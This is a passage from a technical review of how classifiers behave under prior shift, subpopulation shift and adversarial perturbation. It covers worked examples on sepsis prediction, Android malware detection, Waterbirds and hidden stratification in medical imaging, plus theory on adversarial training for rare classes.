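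When the disease is rare, though, nearly all the alarms are false, and the estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose the hospital measured recall and specificity on the earlier test set of 40 positives and 3,960 negatives, and now has 10,000 unlabelled patients, of whom 1% are expected to be sick. The standard deviation of the estimated frequency is then about 0.56 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 2.1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, even though it was measured on almost 4,000 healthy people. Labelling a random sample of about 320 new patients would be equally precise.

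At a frequency of 0.1%, the estimate would be useless even if the hospital knew recall and specificity exactly. Chance variation in the number of flagged patients would alone give the estimate a standard deviation of 0.29 percentage points and make it negative about 37% of the time. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give rare classes negative weights, which they replace with zero. Errors in the estimated frequency carry over to the corrected probabilities. If the hospital estimated a frequency of 2% instead of 1%, the patient in the earlier example would get a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.12.

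Their bound on the squared error also rises as the rare class becomes rarer. It grows with 1/σ², where σ measures how far the confusion matrix is from being non-invertible. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest class in the training population, so 1/σ² is 4 with two equal classes and 10,000 with a rare class of 1%. The theorem applies only if the labelled dataset is large enough, which means roughly 13 million cases at 1%, so the bound suggests that rarity increases the error but not by how much in practice. A weak model may also never predict the rare class, leaving a row of zeros that makes the matrix non-invertible. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of decisions, or merging classes.

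Their main accuracy experiments do not test this situation. For handwritten digits, they trained on ten equally frequent classes and then changed the frequencies in the new data, so every row of the confusion matrix was estimated from many examples.

A small violation of the assumption can distort the estimate as much as noise can. If the false positive rate at the new hospital is 6% instead of 5%, perhaps because its healthy patients are older, the estimated frequency rises from 1% to 2.3%. Lipton and colleagues propose checking the assumption without new labels by reweighting the old cases by the estimated frequencies and testing whether their features match those of the new patients. They also advise against correcting a model unless a test has found a shift, since an unnecessary correction can make the model worse.

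### Under 0.3 points, or most of the recall

The harm from prior shift depends heavily on what the researcher measures. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found very little harm. They trained generative models on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, and used them to produce artificial images for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. They trained an image network on 5,000 of these images and tested it on 2,000 others. They varied the class proportions of the training images or the amount of random noise added to their pixels, but always tested on clean images with balanced classes.

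| Training images | Test accuracy, three seeds | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no noise | 97.67 ± 0.10 | |
| 50/30/20, no noise | 97.45 ± 0.13 | −0.22 |
| 70/20/10, no noise | 97.38 ± 0.20 | −0.28 |
| Balanced, moderate noise (0.10) | 95.70 ± 0.87 | −1.97 |
| Balanced, strong noise (0.15) | 76.92 ± 13.02 | −20.75 |

(The noise levels are standard deviations on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1.)

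The skewed classes hardly affected test scores, while strong noise lowered them by about 20 points, a rough figure because the three noisy runs varied so much. The networks trained on noisy images still scored 98% on validation images with the same noise, so the mismatch between noisy training images and clean test images caused the drop.

Khorasani and colleagues show that the noise levels they tested hurt more than the class proportions they tested, but not that the two shifts were equally large. They claim that noise did far more harm than imbalance at a comparable distance between the training and test distributions, which their appendix contradicts. They calculate that distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, from class proportions alone, so it ignores noise. It is 0.293 for the 70/20/10 split and close to zero for every balanced set, however noisy.

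The design also makes prior shift look mild. The rarest class had about 500 of the 5,000 images, an imbalance ratio of 7, whereas a class with a frequency of 0.1% would have had only 5 images. The classes are also easy to tell apart, since the best possible classifier would be right 99.77% of the time. For most images the evidence favours the correct class by far more than 7 to 1, so a sevenfold error in the prior changes few decisions. The same error would change many more decisions where the classes overlap.

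Accuracy on a balanced test set also does not measure how often a detection of the class would be correct if the class were rare. Suppose a network recognises 98% of wild animals and mistakes 1% of other animals for wild ones. Its precision for wild animals is 0.98 when they make up a third of the images, but 0.09 when they make up one in a thousand.

Guéneau and colleagues study the false discovery proportion, which is one minus precision. They prove that for any fixed classifier it never falls as positives become rarer in the test population. This follows from the precision formula, assuming the distribution of features within each class stays the same. A more useful consequence is that if users can tolerate only a certain proportion of false alarms, the best achievable recall cannot rise as positives become rarer, because fewer thresholds meet the limit.

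The loss of recall can be large. Suppose the screening model's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with equal spread, and the hospital allows at most 30% of alarms to be false. Even with the best threshold for each frequency, the hospital can then reach a recall of only about 0.75 when the rare class has a frequency of 10%, 0.30 at 1% and 0.06 at 0.1%.

In simulations with logistic regression, Guéneau and colleagues also varied the share of positives in training from 3% to 50%. At each test frequency, recall under a 30% limit on false alarms was almost the same whatever the training share. This agrees with Khorasani and colleagues' finding that skewed training data did little harm to what the network learned. Studies disagree mostly about where the shift happens and what counts as harm. A change in the training frequency may leave the model's ranking nearly intact, but a fall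 in the frequency where the model is used makes its alarms less trustworthy, even if it ranks well.

### Android malware, at 10% and at 90%

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) changed the class ratio while keeping published malware detectors fixed. It retested two detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malicious. Drebin fits a linear boundary to features extracted from an app's code, and MaMaDroid uses a random forest on patterns in the code's calls to Android functions. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from data that were 86% malware.

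The original tests of the malware detectors MaMaDroid and Drebin had two problems. The share of malware was sometimes unrealistic, and the tests mixed apps from different years, so a detector could train on later versions of the malware it had to find. Pendlebury and colleagues varied both the share of malware and the years of the apps. In a realistic test, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, with 10% malware in the test set. MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.32 and Drebin's was 0.58.

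F1 depends only on recall, the false positive rate and the share of malware, so we can calculate a detector's recall and false positive rate from its F1 scores at two known shares. The last two columns below show the results, which are approximate because the published scores have only two decimals.

| Detector | Malware in training | Split | F1 at 10% malware | F1 at 90% malware | Recall | False positive rate |
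|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | Mixed years | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 | About 1% |
| Drebin | 10% | In time order | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.45 | About 1% |
| Drebin | 90% | In time order | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 24% |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | Mixed years | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.74 | Under 1% |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | In time order | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Under 1% |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | In time order | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 50% |

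Prior shift explains the fall in MaMaDroid's F1 from 0.96 to 0.30 when it was trained on 90% malware. A detector that flags half of all legitimate apps has a precision of about 0.95 when one app in ten is legitimate, but only 0.18 when nine in ten are, with the same recall and specificity. The high false positive rate probably comes partly from training on so much malware, which biases the detector towards flagging apps. Going from 90% to 10% malware divides the prior odds by 81, so the usual correction would make the detector flag far fewer apps.

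When Pendlebury and colleagues put the data in time order, Drebin's recall fell by about half and MaMaDroid's by almost three quarters, while their false positive rates stayed about the same. The cause was a change in the malware itself, not prior shift. When a test mixes the years, the training set usually includes some member of each malware family, but a detector in real use must detect families that did not exist when it was trained, and adjusting the prior cannot help it recognise them.

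The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even classifiers retrained on newer apps may not perform consistently over time.

The realistic share of malware is uncertain. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates from 6% to 18.8% and settled on 10%. With a recall of 0.45 and a false positive rate of 1%, precision would be about 0.74 at the lowest estimate and 0.91 at the highest. They also left out the roughly 13% of apps that only a few antivirus programs flagged, so the classes in the test were probably easier to separate than those a real detector faces.

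### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, built a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7% of the stays. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

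Prior shift could partly explain the false alarms. If the scores in each class are roughly normal with equal spread, a ROC area of 0.63 and a recall of one third imply a false positive rate of about 18%. At a frequency of 7%, only about 12% of the alarms would then be correct. If the model had been developed where sepsis was twice as common, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 23% there. The difference in frequency could therefore have halved the precision, though precision would have been poor in both places.

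Prior shift could also explain part of the model's poor calibration. If the frequency built into the model were too high, the model would overstate every patient's odds by the same factor, and the hospital could correct the predicted risks without retraining.

Prior shift cannot explain the low ROC area, because that area does not depend on how common sepsis is. Sampling noise cannot explain it either, because with about 2,700 cases of sepsis the standard deviation of the estimated area is only about 0.006, or a little more since some patients were admitted repeatedly. Prior shift also cannot make a model with good recall miss two thirds of the cases at the same threshold. A hospital that set a stricter threshold than Epic did would miss more cases, but because of how it used the model rather than a change in the population.

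Changing the definition of sepsis moves some patients from one class to the other, so it changes the features of both classes as well as their frequencies. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model that accurately predicts which patients will receive a billing code for sepsis can still be poor at predicting who is about to develop it. Correcting the prior would not help, because the model would still rank patients by the wrong outcome.

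The patients may have differed too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first Epic model with ROC areas from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Under pure prior shift, these areas would have differed only by noise. Some of the spread could come from how researchers scored the model, since it makes repeated predictions during a stay, and judging each one separately is a different test from taking the patient's highest score over the whole stay. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, says that the frequency of sepsis and the case definition both strongly influence reported performance, but of the two, only the definition can change the ROC area.

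To separate these causes, researchers could keep the model's scores for one set of hospital stays and label the stays with both definitions. Any difference in ROC area would come from the definition, because the patients and scores would be identical. They could then use one definition at several hospitals and compare recall and specificity at the same threshold. If both stayed constant while precision varied, prior shift would be enough to explain the difference between hospitals.

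Epic's second version changed several of these things at once. The first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, while the second uses boosted trees trained on each hospital's own data, with a clinical consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found ROC areas from 0.82 to 0.92. It ranked patients much better than the first, but its precision was still low and staff still faced many alerts. Under the same normal model, catching 80% of sepsis cases at a frequency of 7% would give a precision of about 0.16 if the ROC area were 0.82, and about 0.32 if it were 0.92.

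## When the mix of groups or subtypes changes

Mixture shift is a change in the proportions of groups or subtypes while the distribution of cases within each one stays the same. For example, if a care home opens near a hospital, many more of the people the hospital screens may be over eighty, even if the disease stays as common as before. Prior shift is the special case in which the groups are the classes.

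### Share times error, added up

A model's average error is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the population multiplied by the error rate in that group:

average error = π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ + … + π_K R_K.

Mixture shift changes the group shares π but not the error rates R within each group. Suppose a model errs on 3% of patients under eighty and 40% of older ones. If older patients make up 5% of the total, the average error is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 40%, or 4.9%. If they make up 30%, the average error rises to 14.1%. The model's error rate on older patients was just as high before, but there were too few of them to raise the average much.

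Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove a general formula for this. For any fixed model,

change in average error = d × (R_max − R_min) × A.

Here d is the share of the population that would have to switch groups to turn the old mixture into the new one, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest group error rates. A is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the direction of the move. It is 1 if the whole move is from the lowest-error group to the highest-error group, and −1 if the move is the reverse. In the example, d is 0.25, the error rates are 37 points apart and A is 1, so the average rises by 9.25 points. If the same quarter of the population moved from the under-eighties to a third group with an error rate of 10% instead, A would be 0.19 and the average would rise by 1.75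 points.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it needs no experimental support. It is useful in practice because it shows that reducing the gap between R_max and R_min limits the effect of a mixture shift. Developers can try to reduce that gap, even though they cannot control who will come to the next hospital. If every group had the same error rate, no mixture shift could change the average error rate.

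Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is also the lowest average accuracy that any mix of the groups could produce, which occurs when every example comes from that group.

### Birds on the wrong background

Unequal error rates often come from a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. For example, photographs of ducks usually include water, so a model can identify most ducks by detecting water, but it will then miss a duck in a field.

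Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each one as a waterbird or a landbird according to its species, and pasted it onto a picture of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the group sizes:

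| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

The classes are mildly imbalanced, with 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird in training, but the largest group is 62 times the size of the smallest.

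A simplified version of the task shows why a model can get the few exceptions wrong. Suppose there are equally many birds of each kind, a bird's shape alone gives the right answer 90% of the time on either background, and the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time. When the two cues disagree, the background is right about two times in three, so a model makes the fewest errors by following it. That model gets only 5% of the images wrong, but these are all of the exceptions. If only 85% of the birds had matching backgrounds, shape would be the better guide, and the best model would get 10% of every group wrong.

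Kim and colleagues prove a more general result for two groups, one where the misleading feature always agrees with the label and one where it always disagrees. When models minimise the average loss, the rare group's loss minus the common group's loss never falls as the common group's share of the training data grows. If this difference fell between two shares, at least one of the models trained at those shares would have a higher average loss on its own training mixture than the other model, so it would not be the minimiser.

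Large neural networks complicate this because they can fit every training image, without giving up accuracy on one group to fit another. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds for 300 epochs. It classified every training image correctly, but on test images its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The network had probably memorised many of the exceptions individually, as networks did with some photographs in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, without learning a rule that covered new ones.

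Two other training runs, which made it harder for the network to memorise, support this explanation. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% on training images and 21.3% on test images. With only one epoch of training, the figures were 7.1% and 6.7%. Average test accuracy was still about 94% to 96% in both runs. Worst-group test accuracy was far higher after full training, so fitting the exceptions did help the network classify some new ones, but much less than the perfect training score suggests.

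The network's internal features also contain more information about the birds than its predictions use. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps those features and retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data. Luo and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 92.9%. Networks trained on Waterbirds share the same misleading cue, so their failure differs from the one in D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests, where equally accurate models performed differently from one another.

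The average of 97.3% should also be interpreted with care, because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but 11% of the test set. If they are the worst group, a 40% error rate among them lowers the weighted average by 0.5 points, but it would lower a plain average over the test images by 4.4 points.

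Having so many exceptions in the test set makes the worst-group score more reliable. With 642 images of waterbirds on land, an accuracy of 60% has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A test set of the same size with the training proportions would have only 68 such images, and the standard deviation would be 5.9 points.

### Worst-group results in 2026

Recent methods have greatly reduced the gap on Waterbirds. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare standard training with Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. They also propose POTER, which gives more weight to training images whose features resemble those of a few known exceptions. SAGE, a method from Luo and colleagues, needs no group labels. It clusters the training images by appearance and generates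 extra images for the sparse clusters.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 62.6% | 97.3% | Jo and colleagues |
| Standard training | None | 73.2% | 90.8% | Luo and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 92.7% | Jo and colleagues |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 92.7% | Jo and colleagues |
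| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 93.3% | Luo and colleagues |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 93.5% | Luo and colleagues |

The two results for standard training differ by more than 10 points. This gap is more likely to come from differences in training settings and seeds than from test-set noise, because Waterbirds has a fixed test set. Luo and colleagues' three runs alone had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The measured improvement over standard training therefore depends a good deal on which paper's baseline is used. The two averages are probably not comparable, since papers can weight the groups differently.

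These results also depend on having correct labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels at random, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%. With 30% flipped, it fell to 52.2%, while POTER's was still 85.3%. A little noise lowers accuracy this much because the groups differ so much in size. Flipping 10% of the labels mislabels about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds, and leaves about 50 real waterbirds on land with correct labels. A method that concentrates on images with a high loss will then concentrate mostly on mislabeled ones.

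The training data must also contain some exceptions. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set had none. Such a dataset gives no evidence of whether the label refers to the bird or the background.

The benefit of including more exceptions also depends on which images are selected. In one set of experiments in *Mind the Tail* (2026), networks trained on a randomly selected part of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Including more exceptions, again chosen at random, raised it to 63.7%. With the same group sizes but the most difficult images from each group, it was 52.2%, about the same as without the extra exceptions.

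### When a small group has bad labels

A rare group can also have a high error rate because its labels are less accurate. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms from three makes of scanner. Hologic machines produced 89% of the images and Fujifilm machines 2.7%. For one make at a time, they changed the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two dense categories.

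When the errors were confined to Fujifilm images, recall on those images fell from 0.923 to 0.750, while recall on Hologic images went from 0.915 to 0.914. The test set had nearly 500 dense Fujifilm images, so a 17-point drop is far larger than test-set noise, even allowing for several images from the same patient. But this drop would lower overall recall by only about half a point.

The network could tell the scanners apart perfectly, which seems to have kept the damage within one group. When Stanley and colleagues introduced label errors at the same rate in a random third of all the images, recall hardly changed in any part of the data, even though this produced more than ten times as many wrong labels. The decision threshold made the small group's problem worse. Stanley and colleagues chose a single threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 10%, so the Hologic images largely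 determined it. The wrong labels had lowered the scores of dense Fujifilm images, and many no longer reached the threshold.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

An analyst can calculate worst-group accuracy only for labelled groups, and rare subtypes are usually unlabelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets of cases within a class that affect how a model trains or performs.

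Their main example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Labelling the test cases by hand confirmed the pattern. The overall ROC area was a respectable 0.87, but it was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

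About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, and the network did best on these patients, whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. Untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal, were the harder subtype. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, every case would be of this subtype, so the network's score of 0.77 on it would be a better guide to performance than the overall score of 0.87.

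The published ROC areas are slightly inconsistent. If all three used the same negative X-rays, the overall area would be 0.91, the average of the two subtype areas weighted by each subtype's share. The researchers may have compared each subtype with different negatives. That would make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it probably wouldn't explain all 17 points.

Rarity alone doesn't make a subtype hard to classify. In a second dataset, the task was to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of the arm, from shoulder to fingers. Metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the X-rays, but its ROC area was 0.98 because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% and had an ROC area of 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Maxson and colleagues also warn against assuming that every small subtype is difficult.

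Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding hidden subtypes. Experts can list and label the subtypes in advance, but they may leave out an important one. Someone can read through the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may not notice a very rare pattern. A program can also cluster the cases by the network's internal features and look for clusters with many errors. For collapsed lungs, 84% of the cases in a cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. On the arm X-rays, clustering didn't separate the known subtypes.

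*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If the network's features no longer contain that variation, clustering them cannot find it. Hospital records don't necessarily solve the problem, because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, the failures that matter to doctors don't always coincide with the recorded attributes.

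### Why a class score follows its largest subtype

Recall weights the subtypes of a class by their size, so if a subtype makes up 10% of the positives, improving its recall by 10 points raises the recall of the class by only one point. Macro-averaged recall, F1 and ROC area also weight subtypes by size, because they at most balance the classes and not the subtypes within them. This helps explain why Bellinger and colleagues found that all three followed performance on the largest subtype much more closely than on the smallest.

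Bellinger and colleagues proposed correcting the score by giving more weight to test cases from small subtypes. Each rare-class case gets a weight equal to the size of the largest common-class subtype divided by the size of its own subtype, so all subtypes of the rare class have about the same total weight. In the earlier example of a model with recall of 0.95 on nine tenths of the positives and 0.10 on the rest, this weighting lowers overall recall from 0.865 to 0.525. Across their 16 datasets, it raised the correlation between macro-averaged recall and performance on the smallest subtype from 0.56 to 0.69.

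This correction requires the true subtype of every test case. Maxson and colleagues adapted it for test sets without subtype labels, although the training set must still have them. They train a second model to predict each case's subtype, and average the weights according to the predicted probabilities:

weight of case x = sum over subtypes s of P(s given x) × weight of s.

Suppose the two subtypes of a disease have weights of 10 and 90. A patient with a 70% chance of having the first and a 30% chance of having the second gets a weight of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 34. The metric that uses these weights is called predicted-weighted balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is another name for macro-averaged recall.

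On one collection of datasets, the two corrections gave these correlations between the score for the full test set and performance on each subtype:

| Version of balanced accuracy | Correlation with largest subtype | Correlation with smallest subtype |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Weighted by predicted subtype | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Weighted by true subtype | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The predicted weights close about half of the gap. But the published p-values imply that each correlation comes from only eight datasets. With so few, even a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. The direction of the improvement is consistent with the arithmetic of the weights, but its size is very uncertain.

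Both corrections also make the score noisier. If a test set has 40 positives and only four belong to the smaller subtype, giving the subtypes equal weight roughly doubles the standard deviation of recall in the example, from 3.6 points to 7.7. The predicted weights can also be wrong, because a second model trained on the same skewed data may well mistake the rarest subtype for a larger one, which would give those cases too little weight. Neither correction helps with a subtype that is not labeled in the training data.

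### Trying enough slices

Any model will appear to fail on some slice of the data, meaning a subset whose cases share some property, if the analyst tries enough slices. Suppose a model has a recall of exactly 0.80 in every part of the population, and someone tests it on 20 separate slices with 40 positives each. The worst slice will have a measured recall of about 0.68 on average, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one slice will look significantly worse than 0.80 by the usual standard.

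The remedy is to choose the slices before seeing the results, report an interval for each one, and require stronger evidence when there are more slices. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study of hip fractures comes close to this. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures into nine overlapping categories by location and appearance. The network's recall was 0.981 overall, but 0.911 for 81 cervical fractures (breaks through the neck of the thigh bone) and 0.900 for 38 fractures with only subtle signs.

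If the true recall for cervical fractures were 0.981, the probability of the network missing about seven of the 81 would be about 0.1%. Multiplying by nine to allow for the nine categories still gives less than 1%. For subtle fractures the probability is about 0.6%, or 5% after the same correction, so that result is borderline. Subtrochanteric fractures, the rarest category, had a recall of 0.957, but with only 29 cases this is compatible with no real difference from the rest.

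The chest-drain result needs more caution because the radiologist found that slice by looking at errors. Ideally, researchers would search for slices in one half of the data and measure performance on the other. The large gap and the obvious visual cue make it unlikely that the search alone produced the finding, but a fresh set of X-rays would give a fairer estimate of the gap. Waterbirds doesn't have this problem because Sagawa and colleagues defined its four groups when they built the dataset.

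### Do pretrained models narrow the gap?

A model that has learned from a lot of other data might need fewer examples of a rare group. Kim and colleagues tested this on tabular data by comparing TabPFN-3 with other models on five tasks, such as predicting credit default, and on census income data. TabPFN-3 is a network pretrained on artificial tables. It takes a labelled training set as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training. Each group in the study combined one attribute, such as sex, with one value of the label.

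| Model | Mean group accuracy, five tasks | Worst-group accuracy, five tasks | Worst-group accuracy, census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% | 66.1% |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% | 66.8% |
| TabPFN-3, adapted for rare groups | 79.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |

Pretraining alone made little difference. The gap between the mean and the worst group on the five tasks was 26.9 points for XGBoost, which has no pretraining, and 25.8 for TabPFN-3. When the researchers trained on census data from one state and tested on another, worst-group accuracy was 64.3% for XGBoost and 64.2% for TabPFN-3.

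A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests one reason. TabPFN predicts the label of a new case by taking a weighted vote of the labelled examples. In the simulation, the training set had two common groups, each 45% of the data, and two rare groups, each 5%. Examples from the same group received 97% of the weight for a typical case from a common group, but only 23% for a typical case from a rare group. The prediction for the rare case therefore depended mostly on examples from groups where the features relate to the label differently.

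The adapted version changes only 8,320 of the model's parameters (about 0.016%) and leaves its internal representation of the data unchanged. Training these parameters to reduce the loss in the worst of several estimated groups raised the typical share from 23% to 56% in the simulation and raised worst-group accuracy on the five tasks by almost 25 points. The pretrained representation therefore already contained much of the information needed to handle the rare groups, but the original model used it poorly.

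Part of the gap may simply come from class weighting. Each group includes only one value of the label, so giving the groups equal weight also changes how much each class counts. A model with correct probabilities and a threshold of 0.5 can miss many cases of a rare class, which lowers its worst-group accuracy even if it handles every value of the attribute equally well. Lowering the threshold would recover some of those cases without any adaptation. Choosing the best single threshold for each model before comparing them would show how much of the improvement comes from better treatment of the rare groups.

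## Adversarial inputs against rare classes

A change in the population can make a model fail by accident, but an attacker picks inputs to make it fail. If a bank blocks a fraudulent payment, the fraudster can change the amount or the timing and try again.

Attackers also have reasons to concentrate on the rare class. Fraudsters, for example, have a reason to disguise fraudulent payments but not legitimate ones. A detector could therefore have a high average accuracy under attack and still miss most of the fraudulent payments. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Long Tail* that class frequencies do not constrain an attacker. A defence therefore needs a separate score for each class.

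### What the attacker may change

Most of this research uses photographs. The usual threat model lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by at most a fixed amount ε, and assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights. The standard ε is 8/255. On a scale from 0 to 255, a colour value of 100 can then become anything from 92 to 108, which people hardly notice. A model's robust error is

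Pr[ some change δ, with no value of δ larger than ε in size, makes the model misclassify x + δ ],

and its robust accuracy is one minus this. For a single class, the probability covers only images of that class.

A network can resist every change of up to 8/255 per pixel and still misclassify natural edge cases, such as waterbirds on land, because they differ from typical images by far more than that.

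Researchers can't try every permitted change to an image, so they run a particular attack and measure the fraction of images that the network still classifies correctly. This fraction is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how a small change in each colour value would affect the loss, then moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has moved further than ε from the original, PGD pulls it back to the limit. The usual test repeats this 20 times with steps of 2/255. AutoAttack is a stricter test that runs several attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed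 Distributions*, describe it as the strongest attack then known.

The main defence is adversarial training, which chooses the weights that minimise

average over training examples of [ maximum over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation searches for the version of each training image with the highest loss, usually with 10 steps of PGD. The outer minimisation then updates the model's weights on those altered images. With 10 steps, each batch takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The loss is still averaged over training examples, so a class with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in that average.

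### A boundary that moves toward the rare class

*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) proves that adversarial training can make a rare class easier to attack. The theorem concerns two classes and n independent features. Each feature is normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η in the common class and −η in the rare one. The common class is r times as frequent as the rare one, and the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, where ε < η.

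They compare the linear classifier that makes the fewest ordinary errors with the one that makes the fewest errors under attack. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the rare class's error under attack is

Φ( −√n(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n η) ) for the first, and

Φ( −√n(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n(η − ε)) ) for the second.

The formulas differ only in the last denominator. Both classifiers add up the features and place the boundary where the evidence for the rare class just outweighs its low frequency. The attack moves every case towards the other class by ε, so during adversarial training the class averages appear to be only η − ε from zero. Each unit of distance then provides less evidence, so the boundary must move further into the rare class before the evidence outweighs the factor r.

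The table below gives the results for two features, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and an imbalance ratio of 5. The boundary column gives the value of the two features' average at which the decision changes.

| Training | Boundary | Rare class, no attack | Rare class, attacked | Common class, attacked | All cases, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial | −0.80 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
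| Either, with equal classes | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A typical rare case has an average of −1, and the attack can move it to −0.5. At −0.5, the case is still on the correct side of the ordinary model's boundary but on the wrong side of the adversarially trained model's boundary. Adversarial training still reduces overall error under attack from 0.16 to 0.14, because the common class gains more in total than the rare class loses.

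Both classifiers in this model are the best possible for the true distributions, so retraining would put the boundary in the same place every time. The harm to the rare class therefore comes from its small share alone, whereas the boundary that moved between training samples did so because there were few rare examples.

The effect depends on overlap between the classes. With 50 such features instead of two, the rare class's error under attack would be below 0.1% for both classifiers.

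The model also leaves out the main benefit of adversarial training. Its features are all equally easy to attack, so both kinds of training give the same classifier when the classes are equally frequent. Real networks can rely on predictive features that an attacker can easily reverse, and adversarial training trains them to use others. Zhang and colleagues include such easily reversed features in their own two-class model and show that adversarial training reduces the weight on them.

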